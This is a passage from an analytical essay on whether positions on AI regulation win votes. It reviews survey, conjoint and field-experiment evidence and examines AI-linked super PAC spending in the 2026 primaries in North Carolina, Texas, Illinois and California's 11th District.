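These tests are better evidence that messages about AI can win support than answers to a direct question. But random assignment shows the effect of a whole video, and videos on different topics also differ in their promises and tone. Viewers may have responded to the promise of free healthcare, the attack on billionaires or the guaranteed job. Also, the topic that does best can still have a small effect.

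The script doesn't mention safety testing, incident reports or catastrophic risk. Its success would be more encouraging for a candidate who promises to protect workers from AI than for one who sponsored the RAISE Act. The tests also measure support for Democrats in general, so they don't show whether the video would help one Democrat beat another in a primary, where every candidate could run it.

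The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, objected strongly to the presentation. Its *Polling as Propaganda* says that the 75% figure has no credible basis and that mainstream research on AI and employment produces nothing close to it. The script names no source for the projection. ITIF accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation" by measuring how well a false claim moves voters toward Democrats.

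False claims can persuade people, so this doesn't make the measured effect wrong, but the result is harder for a candidate to use. In a campaign, opponents and reporters would dispute the figure, which nobody did in the survey. A candidate who left it out might not get the same effect.

ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of choosing alarming headlines. It says the firm played down a nearly even split between optimists and pessimists and highlighted the finding that most people expected AI smarter than humans to be harmful. This complaint is weaker, because both results are on the same slide, under a heading that says Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF's most fundamental objection is to the design of the questions. It has a better case there, for example against the question about helping workers or letting companies profit, but the video experiments didn't use that question.

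Campaign professionals have a different objection to message tests. A strategist argues in Weekend Reading's *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight* that randomized tests cannot show which messages voters would notice among all the other political messages around them. Survey respondents watch a video because the survey shows it to them, but a voter scrolling through a phone may skip it after two seconds. A message that does well in a test may therefore never reach the people it was meant to persuade.

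### Conjoint experiments

Conjoint experiments imitate the choice voters face between candidates who differ in many ways at once. Respondents see two candidate profiles side by side and pick one. Researchers randomize the features of each profile, and each respondent usually makes several choices, with new profiles for each.

Imagine a Democratic primary in which candidates differ on only two issues. Each candidate either favors or opposes strict AI rules, and either favors or opposes a cap on rents. Suppose respondents choose the four possible candidates at these rates:

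| Candidate's positions | How often respondents choose the candidate |
|---|---|
| For AI rules, for a rent cap | 66% |
| For AI rules, against a rent cap | 40% |
| Against AI rules, for a rent cap | 60% |
| Against AI rules, against a rent cap | 34% |

Candidates who favor AI rules win 53% of the time (the mean of 66% and 40%), and candidates who oppose them win 47% (the mean of 60% and 34%). The average effect of the AI position is therefore 6 percentage points. The same calculation gives 26 points for the rent cap. Because the researchers assign the two positions independently, candidates who favor AI rules are no more likely than the others to favor a rent cap, so positions on the rent cap cannot explain the 6-point difference.

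A poll about AI alone cannot show that rent matters about four times as much as AI. But the 6 points are an average and, like AI's average rank among issues, can hide a small group of people who care intensely about AI. Such a group can even make the average positive when most people mildly prefer the other position.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment on AI regulation in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

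The proposal's aim mattered most. Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a 12-point gap that was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. In roughly 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, which pulls both averages toward 50%. When the aims differed, respondents chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

This preference is clear but much narrower than the 80% to 19% split on a similar question in Fox's May poll. Differences in wording and country may explain some of the gap, though Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety. People in the experiment also had two other features to consider, and any who clicked without reading would have moved the result toward an even split.

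Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents chose between proposals for AI regulation, not between candidates, and saw no party labels, endorsements or positions on other issues. The results show which kind of AI regulation people prefer, but not whether they would give up anything else they want from a candidate to get it.

To answer that question, researchers would have to give hypothetical candidates an AI position along with a party, a career and positions on issues such as rent and healthcare. Political scientists have run many experiments of this kind on other subjects, but very few published ones concern AI policy. Toscano and Stone's comes close, but it left out all other issues. Other experiments on AI and politics have had different aims. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) examined how people react when a party's candidates use AI deceptively. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues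 (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue. There is still no good experimental estimate of how many votes a position on AI wins or loses a candidate in a primary.

### How far campaigns move votes in real elections

Field experiments measure persuasion in real campaigns by randomly choosing which voters or areas receive mail, phone calls, visits or ads, then comparing how people vote or what they say in later interviews. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined the results of 40 such experiments and added nine new ones. Its best estimate was that contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800, which is effectively zero. Kalla and Broockman argue that party labels settle most votes by then, and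 that people have already heard nearly everything a campaign could tell them.

They found a larger effect when campaigns contacted voters long before the election and researchers measured the result immediately. But the effect didn't last in the only two studies in their collection that checked whether an early gain persisted. In one, an experiment in a governor's race, television ads raised support by 5.4 points at first, but the estimate from later interviews was −0.2, no different from zero. In the other, an experiment with mail, the effect fell from 3.0 points to −0.7.

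Tests like Blue Rose's measure reactions within the survey, before the effect has had time to fade. Suppose a video raises a candidate's support by 4 points among people who watch it. If it reaches half of the primary electorate, and three-quarters of the effect is gone by election day, it adds half a point to the candidate's vote share.

Campaigns also persuaded some voters late in general elections when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign worked hard to find voters who would care. Working America, a canvassing organization, used early experiments to decide which voters to visit. In a separate summary, Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported that this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than choosing voters by polling and experience. Opposition to nearly all AI rules could be unpopular enough to make such persuasion possible, but a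 campaign would first have to find the voters who would switch because of it.

Kalla and Broockman also concluded that campaigns can persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to rely on. The evidence is firmer for ballot measures, where the average effect was 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 5.0). The average effect in primaries was 4.5 points, but the confidence interval included zero (−1.4 to 10.4). The two most precise primary experiments, one with automated calls and one with mail, found effects of 0.4 and 1.4 points. None of the primary experiments tested television ads.

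All these figures measure the effect of contacting voters. Kalla and Broockman point out that their evidence does not cover the effect of a candidate's positions. One more mailer about a candidate's AI law might change no votes even if the law had already won some through news coverage.

Television ads may have more effect than mail or phone calls, particularly when voters know little about the candidates. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2021) studied more than 4,500 general-election races from 2000 to 2018. They compared counties where the balance of Democratic and Republican ads differed, including neighboring counties in different television markets. Compared with presidential races, each ad airing had two to four times as much effect in races for governor, the Senate and the House, and 10 to 19 times as much in races for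 other statewide offices, such as attorney general.

These results conflict less with Kalla and Broockman's than they seem to, because the few television experiments in that collection were too imprecise to rule out an effect of a point or two. Sides and his coauthors attribute the difference between offices to how little voters know about candidates for lower ones, so an ad is more likely to tell them something new. The same reasoning should apply to an unfamiliar candidate in a House primary, but the study excluded primary ads.

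*Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* (Bird and Peress, 2025) used surveys of more than 800,000 people from 2000 to 2016. Television markets can cross state lines, so some ads reach people whose own state's primary is not imminent. Bird and Peress used this accidental exposure to separate the effect of the ads from that of candidates' decisions about where to campaign. Ads raised the vote share of the candidate who ran them by about as much as earlier studies had found in general elections. This suggests that the lack of party labels may not make television ads much more powerful in primaries.

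Negative ads helped the candidates who ran them more than positive ads did, but hurt their targets only if the targets were already polling well. Candidates with little support typically gained from being attacked, apparently because the attacks made them look like serious contenders. If the same holds in House primaries, ads like those Leading the Future's network ran against Bores could help a little-known candidate, whatever voters think about AI.

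## North Carolina's 4th District and the other March 2026 primaries

On March 3, 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee won the Democratic primary in North Carolina's 4th District by about one percentage point. Ballotpedia's *North Carolina's 4th Congressional District election, 2026 (March 3 Democratic primary)* gives Foushee 61,779 votes (49.2%), Durham County commissioner Nida Allam 60,607 (48.2%) and Mary Patterson 3,275. The district includes Durham, Chapel Hill and some of Raleigh's western suburbs, and is so Democratic that the primary in effect chose its member of Congress.

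AI was prominent in the last two weeks of the campaign, but the race did not pit a supporter of regulation against an opponent. Public First, a network that wants AI regulated and that Anthropic helps to fund, spent about $1.6 million for Foushee through its Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy. Foushee's opponent, Allam, was the candidate attacking the AI industry hardest, and she campaigned against that money and against a data center proposed for the town of Apex.

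### What the two candidates said about AI

In December 2025, Foushee became one of three co-chairs of the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. The local newspaper INDY Week suggested that this was why the super PAC supported her.

Her fullest statement on AI safety came five days before the primary, when the Defense Department was pressing Anthropic to let it use the company's models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a press release, *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic Over Mass Surveillance* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2026), she urged the department to withdraw any such demands and objected to weapons that operate without meaningful human control. She also criticized Anthropic over reports that it was retreating from its own safety commitments, but the statement did not propose a law.

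On the Apex project, Foushee told INDY Week, "I don't support a new data center in the heart of our district." She thought that Congress should regulate data centers, but that the decision belonged to local officials until it did.

Allam supported Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a national moratorium on building data centers until the government regulates them. She promised to fight the Apex project and to refuse money from the AI industry. At a press conference in Apex, she called higher electricity bills near data centers an "AI tax". Her campaign's account of the event, Nida for Congress' *NIDA ALLAM RALLIES WITH APEX ORGANIZERS TO SAY NO TO ‘AI TAX’* (2026), described her as the only candidate who had opposed the project. Foushee's remark to INDY Week that same week suggests that she did not want the data center either, but only Allam wanted Congress to stop others like it.

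Voters worried about AI could reasonably have preferred either candidate, depending on what worried them. Allam was the clearer choice for voters concerned about electricity bills, data centers or the industry's political influence. Foushee had said more about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and her commission post gave her some say over her party's AI policy.

Voters worried about catastrophic risk had a harder choice and could reasonably have picked either candidate. A network that works on that risk supported Foushee, and she had publicly defended safety commitments. But a national moratorium could slow the training of more powerful models by limiting computing power, even if its supporters mainly wanted lower bills. It would not require developers to test models or report incidents, though, and some construction might move abroad.

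This makes the result a poor measure of whether worry about AI turns into votes for regulation, because people who wanted AI regulated could have seen either candidate as closer to their view. At most, the primary tested how voters felt about data centers and AI companies' money. Darrell West, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, saw it as a broader litmus test of how voters feel about AI, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*.

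### Signs of a data-center vote

Justice Democrats, a progressive group that backed Allam, released a poll in which 63% of residents in the district said data centers hurt their community by raising utility costs and harming the environment. Allam won 48% of the primary vote, but the two figures cover different groups of people, and residents who objected to data centers could also vote for Foushee, who did not support the Apex project either.

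Nearly 5,000 people signed a petition against the Apex data center, more than four times Foushee's margin of victory. The signers resemble one of Converse's issue publics. They could largely explain why the race was so close if most of them were eligible to vote in the primary and voted for Allam only because of the data center. But some may have lived outside the district, and others may have preferred Allam for different reasons.

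The county results are mixed. With most votes counted, Allam led in Durham County and in Wake County, which includes Apex, while Foushee led in Orange and Chatham counties, according to ABC11's *Allam concedes to Foushee in hard-fought Congressional race* (2026). Chatham had imposed a one-year moratorium on data centers in February. If data centers had driven votes everywhere, Allam might have won Chatham too, though voters there may have felt that their county had already dealt with the issue. Allam had also courted immigrant communities in western Wake, so her lead in Wake could have had little to do with Apex.

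A week after the primary, the Apex Town Council took a first step toward a temporary moratorium of its own. Local government gave residents who wanted to stop the project a more direct way to do it than replacing their member of Congress.

### Trump, Israel, Iran and a new map

Most of the campaign was about issues other than AI. Allam, 32, argued that Foushee, 69, was not fighting President Trump hard enough. Allam wanted to abolish Immigration and Customs Enforcement, while Foushee wanted to defund it and reform the immigration system. NPR's *Nida Allam concedes to Valerie Foushee in closely-watched primary* (2026) presented the race as an early test of Democrats' appetite for generational change. Sanders, the Sunrise Movement and gun control activist David Hogg backed Allam, while Representative Jim Clyburn, EMILY's List and the Congressional Black Caucus's political committee backed Foushee.

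The two had also run against each other in 2022, when Foushee won by nine points. The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, spent almost $2.5 million supporting her that year, according to The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives*. Foushee rejected AIPAC's money for 2026, but Allam kept criticizing her for having taken it before.

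On the weekend before the primary, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation. On Monday, Allam released an ad that said Foushee's ads came from "the same AI corporation who powered Trump's attacks on Iran" and criticized Foushee for taking donations from weapons manufacturers. Because the ad attacked both AI money and the war, even a poll of the people it persuaded might not have shown which issue mattered to them.

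Redistricting may have mattered more than any ad. Since 2022, Republican legislators had removed areas from the district that supplied about 22% of Foushee's votes that year but only 5% of Allam's. Without those areas, Foushee's 2022 lead would have been about 700 votes instead of about 8,100. The new map also added voters in western Wake who knew both candidates less well. A close race was therefore likely before any AI group got involved, so the fall in Foushee's margin from nine points to one is not evidence of a voter backlash against AI.

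### Did AI money buy the seat?

"The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress," Allam wrote when she conceded.

The super PAC's spending was large enough to matter. It was almost three times the $554,812 that Foushee's own campaign had raised by February 11. It was also close to half of the $3.56 million that groups favoring AI safeguards had spent on all 2026 races by April 10, according to the tracker run by Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy.

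On the day before the primary, *Last-minute money boosts Allam in NC-04 Dem primary, but Foushee holds edge* (Leslie and Kingdollar, 2026) put total outside spending at $4,468,582, with 53% favoring Foushee, or about $2.4 million for her and $2.1 million for Allam. Without Jobs and Democracy's spending, Foushee would have had roughly $800,000 in outside support, and Allam's outside supporters would have outspent hers by more than two to one.

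The race was also close. Allam would have won if 587 of Foushee's voters, less than half a percent of everyone who voted, had switched to her. The most precise primary experiments that Kalla and Broockman collected found effects of about that size or larger, so the ads for Foushee could have decided the race.

But this argument applies equally to almost anything else that helped Foushee, because in a race this close, many things can each have been necessary for the result. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, declined to endorse Allam, and some of her supporters blamed them for the loss. The new map might have been slightly more favorable to Foushee. American Priorities, a super PAC that opposes pro-Israel groups, spent about $1.1 million on Allam, and Foushee's supporters could equally say that this money nearly bought the seat.

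The timing of the votes also gives some reason to doubt that the ads were decisive. Jobs and Democracy started spending about ten days before the primary. The Intercept reported that Foushee did far better than Allam in early and mail ballots, while Allam surged ahead among in-person voters in Wake County. Some of the voters who gave Foushee her lead probably voted before they had seen many of the ads. This is weak evidence, because early voters differ from election-day voters, and because the war and Allam's last ad could have moved late voters toward Allam.

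The spending may also have lost Foushee votes by giving Allam something to campaign against. The net effect of the AI money is the votes the ads won for Foushee minus the votes the backlash lost. Chris Cooper, a political scientist in North Carolina, told NOTUS that AI money was unlikely to be as toxic among Democrats as AIPAC's. If Cooper is right, the backlash was probably modest, but even a modest backlash would matter in a race decided by 1,172 votes.

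"Bought" also suggests that the money won Foushee's loyalty. She had held the seat since 2023 and publicly criticized Anthropic while the ads were running, though a politician risks little by making a critical statement. Dayen (2026) made a more careful complaint in *The American Prospect*. Jobs and Democracy was also spending $300,000 on ads for Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, another co-chair of the AI commission. A group with money from an AI company was therefore helping two of the three people leading House Democrats' work on AI policy, which is a possible conflict of interest whether or not the ads changed any votes.

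If the money did save Foushee, the race shows that $1.6 million of late advertising can decide a close primary. It would be evidence that worry about AI wins votes only if voters had moved to her because they wanted AI regulated. After the win, Foushee listed regulating AI among her priorities, along with Medicare for All and the cost of groceries. When INDY Week asked her in *Talking with Rep. Foushee After a Close Primary Win* whether the narrow margin seemed like a message that she should change, she said, "I don't think so."

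### Texas

Both AI networks also spent money in Texas's March primaries. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that at least seven candidates for Congress received more than $2.8 million from AI-linked super PACs, and most of the ads did not mention AI.

Leading the Future, which wants light national AI rules, accounted for more than three-quarters of the money and supported only Republicans there. Its ad for Chris Gober called him a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China". An ad for Jessica Steinmann promised to advance American innovation, back law enforcement and make life more affordable. The table shows all four of the network's candidates in Texas and the two it backed in Illinois.

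| Candidate | Primary | Spending by Leading the Future | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober | Texas 10th, Republican | $747,000 | Won |
| Jessica Steinmann | Texas 8th, Republican | $511,000 | Won |
| Jace Yarbrough | Texas 32nd, Republican | $130,000 | Won after his runoff opponent withdrew |
| Tom Sell | Texas 19th, Republican | $579,000, all after the first round | First with 40%; went to a runoff |
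| Melissa Bean | Illinois 8th, Democratic | $1.1 million | Won |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | Illinois 2nd, Democratic | $1.4 million | Lost |

The wins in Texas are not evidence that Republican voters there wanted light AI regulation, because the ads hardly raised the issue. The spending still made up nearly half of all advertising for Gober.

A Texas voter looking for the candidate who favored stronger AI rules would have learned little from Public First's spending. The network spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a Republican who wanted uniform national rules and promised to help write Trump's AI framework into law. That framework urges Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while Public First says it wants to preserve state authority over AI. The network also spent almost $480,000 on Carlos De La Cruz, another Republican, who supported AI development and tighter controls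 on chip exports. De La Cruz went to a runoff.

Its one Democrat, former Representative Colin Allred, was closer to the network's position. He wanted a federal framework that left state laws in place, and Public First spent nearly $150,000 to support him. But his runoff opponent, Representative Julie Johnson, had also called on Congress to regulate AI. Their sharpest dispute about AI was over a chatbot on Allred's website that answered questions as his puppy. Johnson said it spread misinformation.

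### Illinois

The candidates in the March 17 Democratic primary in Illinois's 2nd District held a wider range of positions on AI than those in North Carolina's primary. The Chicago Sun-Times' *As artificial intelligence PAC supports Jesse Jackson Jr., his campaign welcomes AI* (2026) describes their positions. Jesse Jackson Jr., who had previously represented the district, wanted the district to be "very first in AI". County commissioner Donna Miller favored both AI development and "thoughtful federal regulation". State Senators Robert Peters and Willie Preston had both voted to regulate AI, and Peters co-chaired a state task force on it.

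Miller won, Jackson came second and Peters was a distant third. A voter who judged the candidates by their records on regulation would have had good reason to choose Peters or Preston, but few people did. The ads did little to help voters compare those records. NBC News found that Leading the Future's ads for Jackson and Bean praised their votes for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake also spent about $817,000 against Peters, and a group linked to AIPAC spent nearly $4.4 million for Miller, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*. The AIPAC-linked group spent three times as much on Miller as Leading the Future spent on Jackson.

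Public First's super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, planned to campaign against Jackson but withdrew. CBS News' *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in the Illinois primary elections* counted about $1 million in negative spending by the group, which had filed its plans on March 6, the day of a memorial service for Jackson's father, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson. Members of the Congressional Black Caucus objected, and by March 8 the group had filed to cancel the spending, as *Bobby Rush’s voice gets AI boost in Jesse Jackson Jr. campaign ad* (2026) reported. Jackson's defeat therefore cannot be credited to those ads.

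Bean's win in the 8th District is almost as hard to attribute to AI money. An AIPAC-linked group spent $3.9 million supporting her, more than three times as much as Leading the Future did. One of the candidates she beat, Junaid Ahmed, had promised to take on the AI lobby, according to The Nation (2026).

In the 7th District, State Representative La Shawn Ford, who had supported state laws to regulate AI and cryptocurrency, won comfortably even though Fairshake spent about $2.5 million against him. Ford and Peters both had pro-regulation records and faced Fairshake's attacks, but Peters finished far behind. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, told CBS News that voters could not easily tell progressives from moderates on AI. He said people were wary of the technology, "but they don't know what to think yet."

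## California's 11th District: Scott Wiener

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, finished first in the June 2, 2026 primary for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi had held since 1987.

With all but a few thousand ballots counted, Wiener had just under 41% of the vote, according to 48 Hills' *Chakrabarti endorses Chan; Congressional race could be very close* (2026). Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, had close to 30%, and Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, had 17.8%. Under California's top-two rule, Wiener and Chan, both Democrats, faced each other again in November. *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race* (Gilman and Zhou, 2026) reported that Wiener led 57% to 43% in the first results, with 29% of the votes accounted for. Chan conceded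 the next day.

Wiener, a well-known author of AI safety laws, won twice in the city where several leading AI companies are based. The results might have looked the same whether worry about AI won him votes or few people voted on AI at all.

### Housing, Israel and Pelosi's endorsement

The three leading candidates agreed on much of what Democratic voters cared about. All three supported Medicare for All and wanted to abolish or defund Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to The Intercept's *Establishment Dems Stave Off the Left in Key California Congressional Primaries* (2026). Immigration enforcement was a prominent issue, and Wiener had written a state law against masked federal agents, but voters who wanted a tough line on the agency could choose any of the three.

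The candidates disagreed more about Israel. Chakrabarti wanted a total arms embargo, while Wiener and Chan favored conditions on offensive weapons. In January Wiener declined to say whether Israel was committing genocide in Gaza, then said four days later that it was. He lost his post as co-chair of the legislature's Jewish caucus over the change, which also upset many Jewish constituents. Protesters on the other side kept disrupting his events over his earlier positions. On the last weekend, Drop Site News reported that pro-Israel groups were secretly funding a super PAC that supported Chan. The Jerusalem Post reported that a person familiar with one of the groups had denied this to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency.

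Wiener was best known for his work on housing. He had spent a decade writing laws to make cities allow more construction, particularly near public transit. Chan emphasized tenant protections and local affordability, and labor unions backed her. Pelosi endorsed her a few weeks before the primary, and she easily beat Chakrabarti even though he put $10 million of his own money into the race. Jason McDaniel, a political scientist at San Francisco State University, told Axios (*What millions couldn't buy in California's two biggest races*) that voters often rely on endorsements, shared values and community ties instead of comparing platforms closely. If so, many of Wiener's voters may have known him mainly as a local politician who wanted more housing.

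### How AI came up

Wiener campaigned on AI. His campaign's *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026) opened with AI, said Congress had done nothing to govern it, and called him the first American legislator to prove he could "take on Big Tech" and pass sweeping AI guardrails. On primary night, he wrote that voters were ready for a new vision on five subjects, listing "smart guardrails on AI" third, after housing and immigration enforcement and before healthcare and clean energy.

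Chakrabarti attacked Wiener's AI record as too weak. According to New India Abroad, he accused Wiener of meeting industry lobbyists and then watering down his AI legislation until it was "practically meaningless", and promised to push for stronger laws. The charge had some basis, because SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 did. But Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so the realistic alternative to a weaker law may have been no law.

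This left voters who wanted AI regulated to choose between the candidate who had passed a law and the one who promised a stricter one. None of the three candidates ran on light AI rules, so votes for Wiener cannot be counted as support for regulation, or votes for his rivals as opposition to it.

A poll asking San Franciscans why they chose their candidate would help, but no published poll of the district seems to have asked. Before the primary, Mission Local (2026) quoted a consultant whose arithmetic assumed that Wiener would get about 40%, which is what he got. That suggests the last weeks changed little for him, but it doesn't show how he had built that support, and his AI bills were already well known by then.

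The AI story that drew attention in August was about a satirical chatbot, not regulation. Wiener's campaign launched the chatbot, which imitated Chan, who immigrated from Taiwan at 13, and took it down after it made jokes about her accent. 48 Hills' *Wiener’s attacks on Chan backfire, badly* (2026) called the chatbot racist and sexist. Voters who heard about AI in the San Francisco race that month may well have heard about this story.

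### The money behind Wiener

*Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) reports that spending in support of Wiener came to at least $18 million, compared with $5 million for Chan. Wiener also had a head start, having formed an exploratory committee in 2023 and announced his campaign two weeks before Pelosi said she would retire.

The most visible outside group was Abundant Future, a super PAC. Its early donors included Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple; Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator; and Jeremy Stoppelman, co-founder of Yelp. Mission Local (2026) noted that these donors had spent heavily against progressives in city politics. By spring the group had spent more than $200,000 opposing Chakrabarti, some of it on a mock travel postcard in which he "sends greetings from Maryland".

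A second super PAC, Families for an Affordable SF, had spent more than $260,000 supporting Wiener by the end of March. Gazetteer SF's *Scott Wiener’s super PAC is a dark-money mess* reported that the PAC and the campaign shared paid workers and planned field operations together. A 2024 rule change allows such coordination for canvassing.

The political website Legis1 reported that Abundant Future also received $500,000 from Public First Action, the nonprofit that wants stronger AI safeguards. Chakrabarti complained that an "AI super PAC" was bankrolling Wiener. If he meant this money, he was objecting to a donation from a group that favors more regulation, though it went into the same account as the tech investors' donations and helped pay for the same attacks.

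People worried about catastrophic risk had also raised money for Wiener directly. In October 2025, an online appeal, *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, urged readers to give to his campaign. It quoted an earlier post that rated the New York candidate Alex Bores a slightly better choice for donors because he seemed more likely to keep AI safety a priority.

A candidate's record on AI can therefore help even if no voter cares about it, because it attracts donors whose money pays for mail on other subjects, such as where an opponent comes from. In Wiener's case the effect was probably modest. Public First Action's $500,000 was less than 3% of the spending on his side, and he had plenty of other donors.

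### Why Leading the Future may have stayed out

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light national AI rules, spent heavily against Bores but appears not to have campaigned against Wiener. A midyear article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office lists 28 candidates the network had backed and names Bores as one it had opposed, but doesn't mention a campaign against Wiener.

The reasons are guesswork. The network accepts the amended RAISE Act, which resembles Wiener's SB 53, so it may not have objected much to his law. But that cannot be the whole explanation, since Wiener, like Bores, had pushed for a stronger bill. A better explanation is that attacking Wiener could have helped Chakrabarti, who wanted stricter AI laws, and that Wiener was the clear favorite, with wealthy tech investors already behind him.

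### Tech's other candidates in California

Wiener did much better than the other prominent candidates who had tech money that day. The table draws on Greene's *Tech Billionaires Have Poured Historic Sums Into California Races* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *California 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026). The figures for Matt Mahan and Ethan Agarwal come from counts that were 60% to 64% complete.

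| Candidate | Office | Tech backing | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Mahan | Governor | Sergey Brin, Patrick Collison, Garry Tan | About 4%; eliminated |
| Ethan Agarwal | US House, 17th District | Garry Tan, Stanley Tang | About 6%; eliminated |
| Scott Wiener | US House, 11th District | Abundant Future | About 41%; advanced in first place |
| Ben Allen | Insurance commissioner | A super PAC backed by Chris Larsen | About 20%; advanced in second place |

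A super PAC funded by Larsen and the investor Tim Draper spent large sums supporting two State Assembly candidates, who were also on course to advance. Allen lost in November.

KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results* described the failures as a sign of growing anti-tech sentiment. But 48 Hills' *Chan and Wiener will face off in November* (2026) concluded that "Big Tech money got its way" in San Francisco for the most part. The site's founder has a reason to stress the role of money, because his daughter works for Chan's campaign, but Wiener did finish first.

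The campaign of Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, is the main evidence for an anti-tech vote, but it had many other problems. He entered a statewide race in late January with little name recognition outside the Bay Area. He criticized the Democratic establishment when most Democrats were preoccupied with President Trump, and he attacked Newsom, whom they still liked. Larry Gerston, a political scientist at San Jose State University, called the late entry "a virtual death knell" in the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley bet big on Matt Mahan for governor* (2026). Mahan's former consultant, Eric Jaye, however, blamed the donors, saying their ads made Mahan "look like another tech bro". Jaye had left the campaign in a dispute over strategy, so he had his own decisions to defend.

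Agarwal was challenging Ro Khanna, a sitting member of Congress who took nearly 60% of the vote. Challengers to sitting members usually lose, whoever pays for their ads. Tom Steyer, a billionaire who was not the tech industry's candidate, spent $200 million of his own money on the governor's race and also failed to advance, which suggests that great wealth has limits in a California primary whether or not it comes from the tech industry.

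Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, told Greene that open ties to the tech industry may not help California Democrats. Thad Kousser of the University of California San Diego thought that tech money had not necessarily harmed the candidates, but had failed to make up for their weaknesses. Kousser's explanation fits Wiener's case better, since Wiener took the same kind of money and had fewer weaknesses.

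### Disliking tech wealth and wanting AI rules

Even if some Californians voted against tech money, they were not necessarily voting for AI regulation. Voters can resent billionaires' influence without having an opinion on AI safety testing. Those who want strict testing may also have no objection to a candidate who takes donations from Yelp's co-founder.

In the governor's race, the voters who passed over Mahan, the tech industry's favorite, were probably not demanding AI rules. They put Xavier Becerra and Steve Hilton into the November election. Becerra emphasized affordability, housing and healthcare, and Hilton, a Republican, ran on lower taxes and deregulation.

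In San Francisco, the two attitudes pointed toward different candidates. Wiener had regulated AI companies, but The Intercept (2026) reported that he, Larsen and Tan all opposed a one-time state tax on billionaires and a city tax on the wealthiest businesses. Chakrabarti promised tougher AI laws and attacked Wiener's corporate money, but as Wiener's ads pointed out, he had made his own fortune as an early engineer at the payments company Stripe. 48 Hills (2026) doubted that either attack would make much difference, because anyone who followed local politics already knew both facts. Chan had neither a famous AI law nor a tech fortune, and her campaign also criticized Wiener's tech donors. A voter who mainly wanted to keep tech money out of Congress had good reason to choose her, while one who cared most about catastrophic risk might well have chosen Wiener.

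Polls on tech companies' power do not settle the matter either. Greene cites a 2024 Pew survey in which nearly 80% of Americans thought social media companies had too much influence in politics. Majorities of about the same size support AI regulation, and the two groups probably overlap heavily. But a candidate can satisfy voters who worry about the companies' influence by refusing their donations, without writing any AI legislation.

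The November election was a rough test of how much hostility to tech money could help a candidate. In the June primary, Chan and Chakrabarti together had beaten Wiener by about seven points, and Chakrabarti then endorsed Chan. The other candidates had won only about 11% or 12% combined. If the same people had voted in November, and Wiener had added all of those candidates' supporters but no one else, he would have received about 53%. His 57% in the first count suggests that he also gained some of Chan's or Chakrabarti's primary voters, or did well among people who had skipped the primary. Later ballots may have reduced his share, but the attacks on his donors clearly did not unite the opposition against him.

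### Would Wiener have won without the AI laws?

Wiener's earlier elections give the closest available indication of how he might have done without his AI bills. In November 2020, more than three years before he introduced SB 1047, he won reelection to the State Senate in a district covering San Francisco. He received 57.1% against Jackie Fielder, a Democrat running to his left. In 2026, after he had introduced two well-known AI bills, he had 57% in the first count against another Democrat to his left.

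The match is partly a coincidence. In 2020 Wiener was an incumbent, Fielder did not have Pelosi's endorsement, and the district had different boundaries. The AI bills could have won him several points, and he could have lost as many over Israel. But he had already won a majority in San Francisco before he wrote the bills, so they are not needed to explain how he wins one there.

Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged in July that candidates were not "definitively winning or losing on the AI issue alone". Wiener's victory fits that judgment. It shows that a politician can write the country's best-known AI safety laws and still win a seat in Congress, but not that the laws won him the seat. Even so, the result matters to a state legislator who is afraid to sponsor such a bill. But Wiener faced a rival who called his record too timid, not millions of dollars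 in attack ads from an industry group that considered it too strict.

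## New York's 12th District: Alex Bores and Micah Lasher

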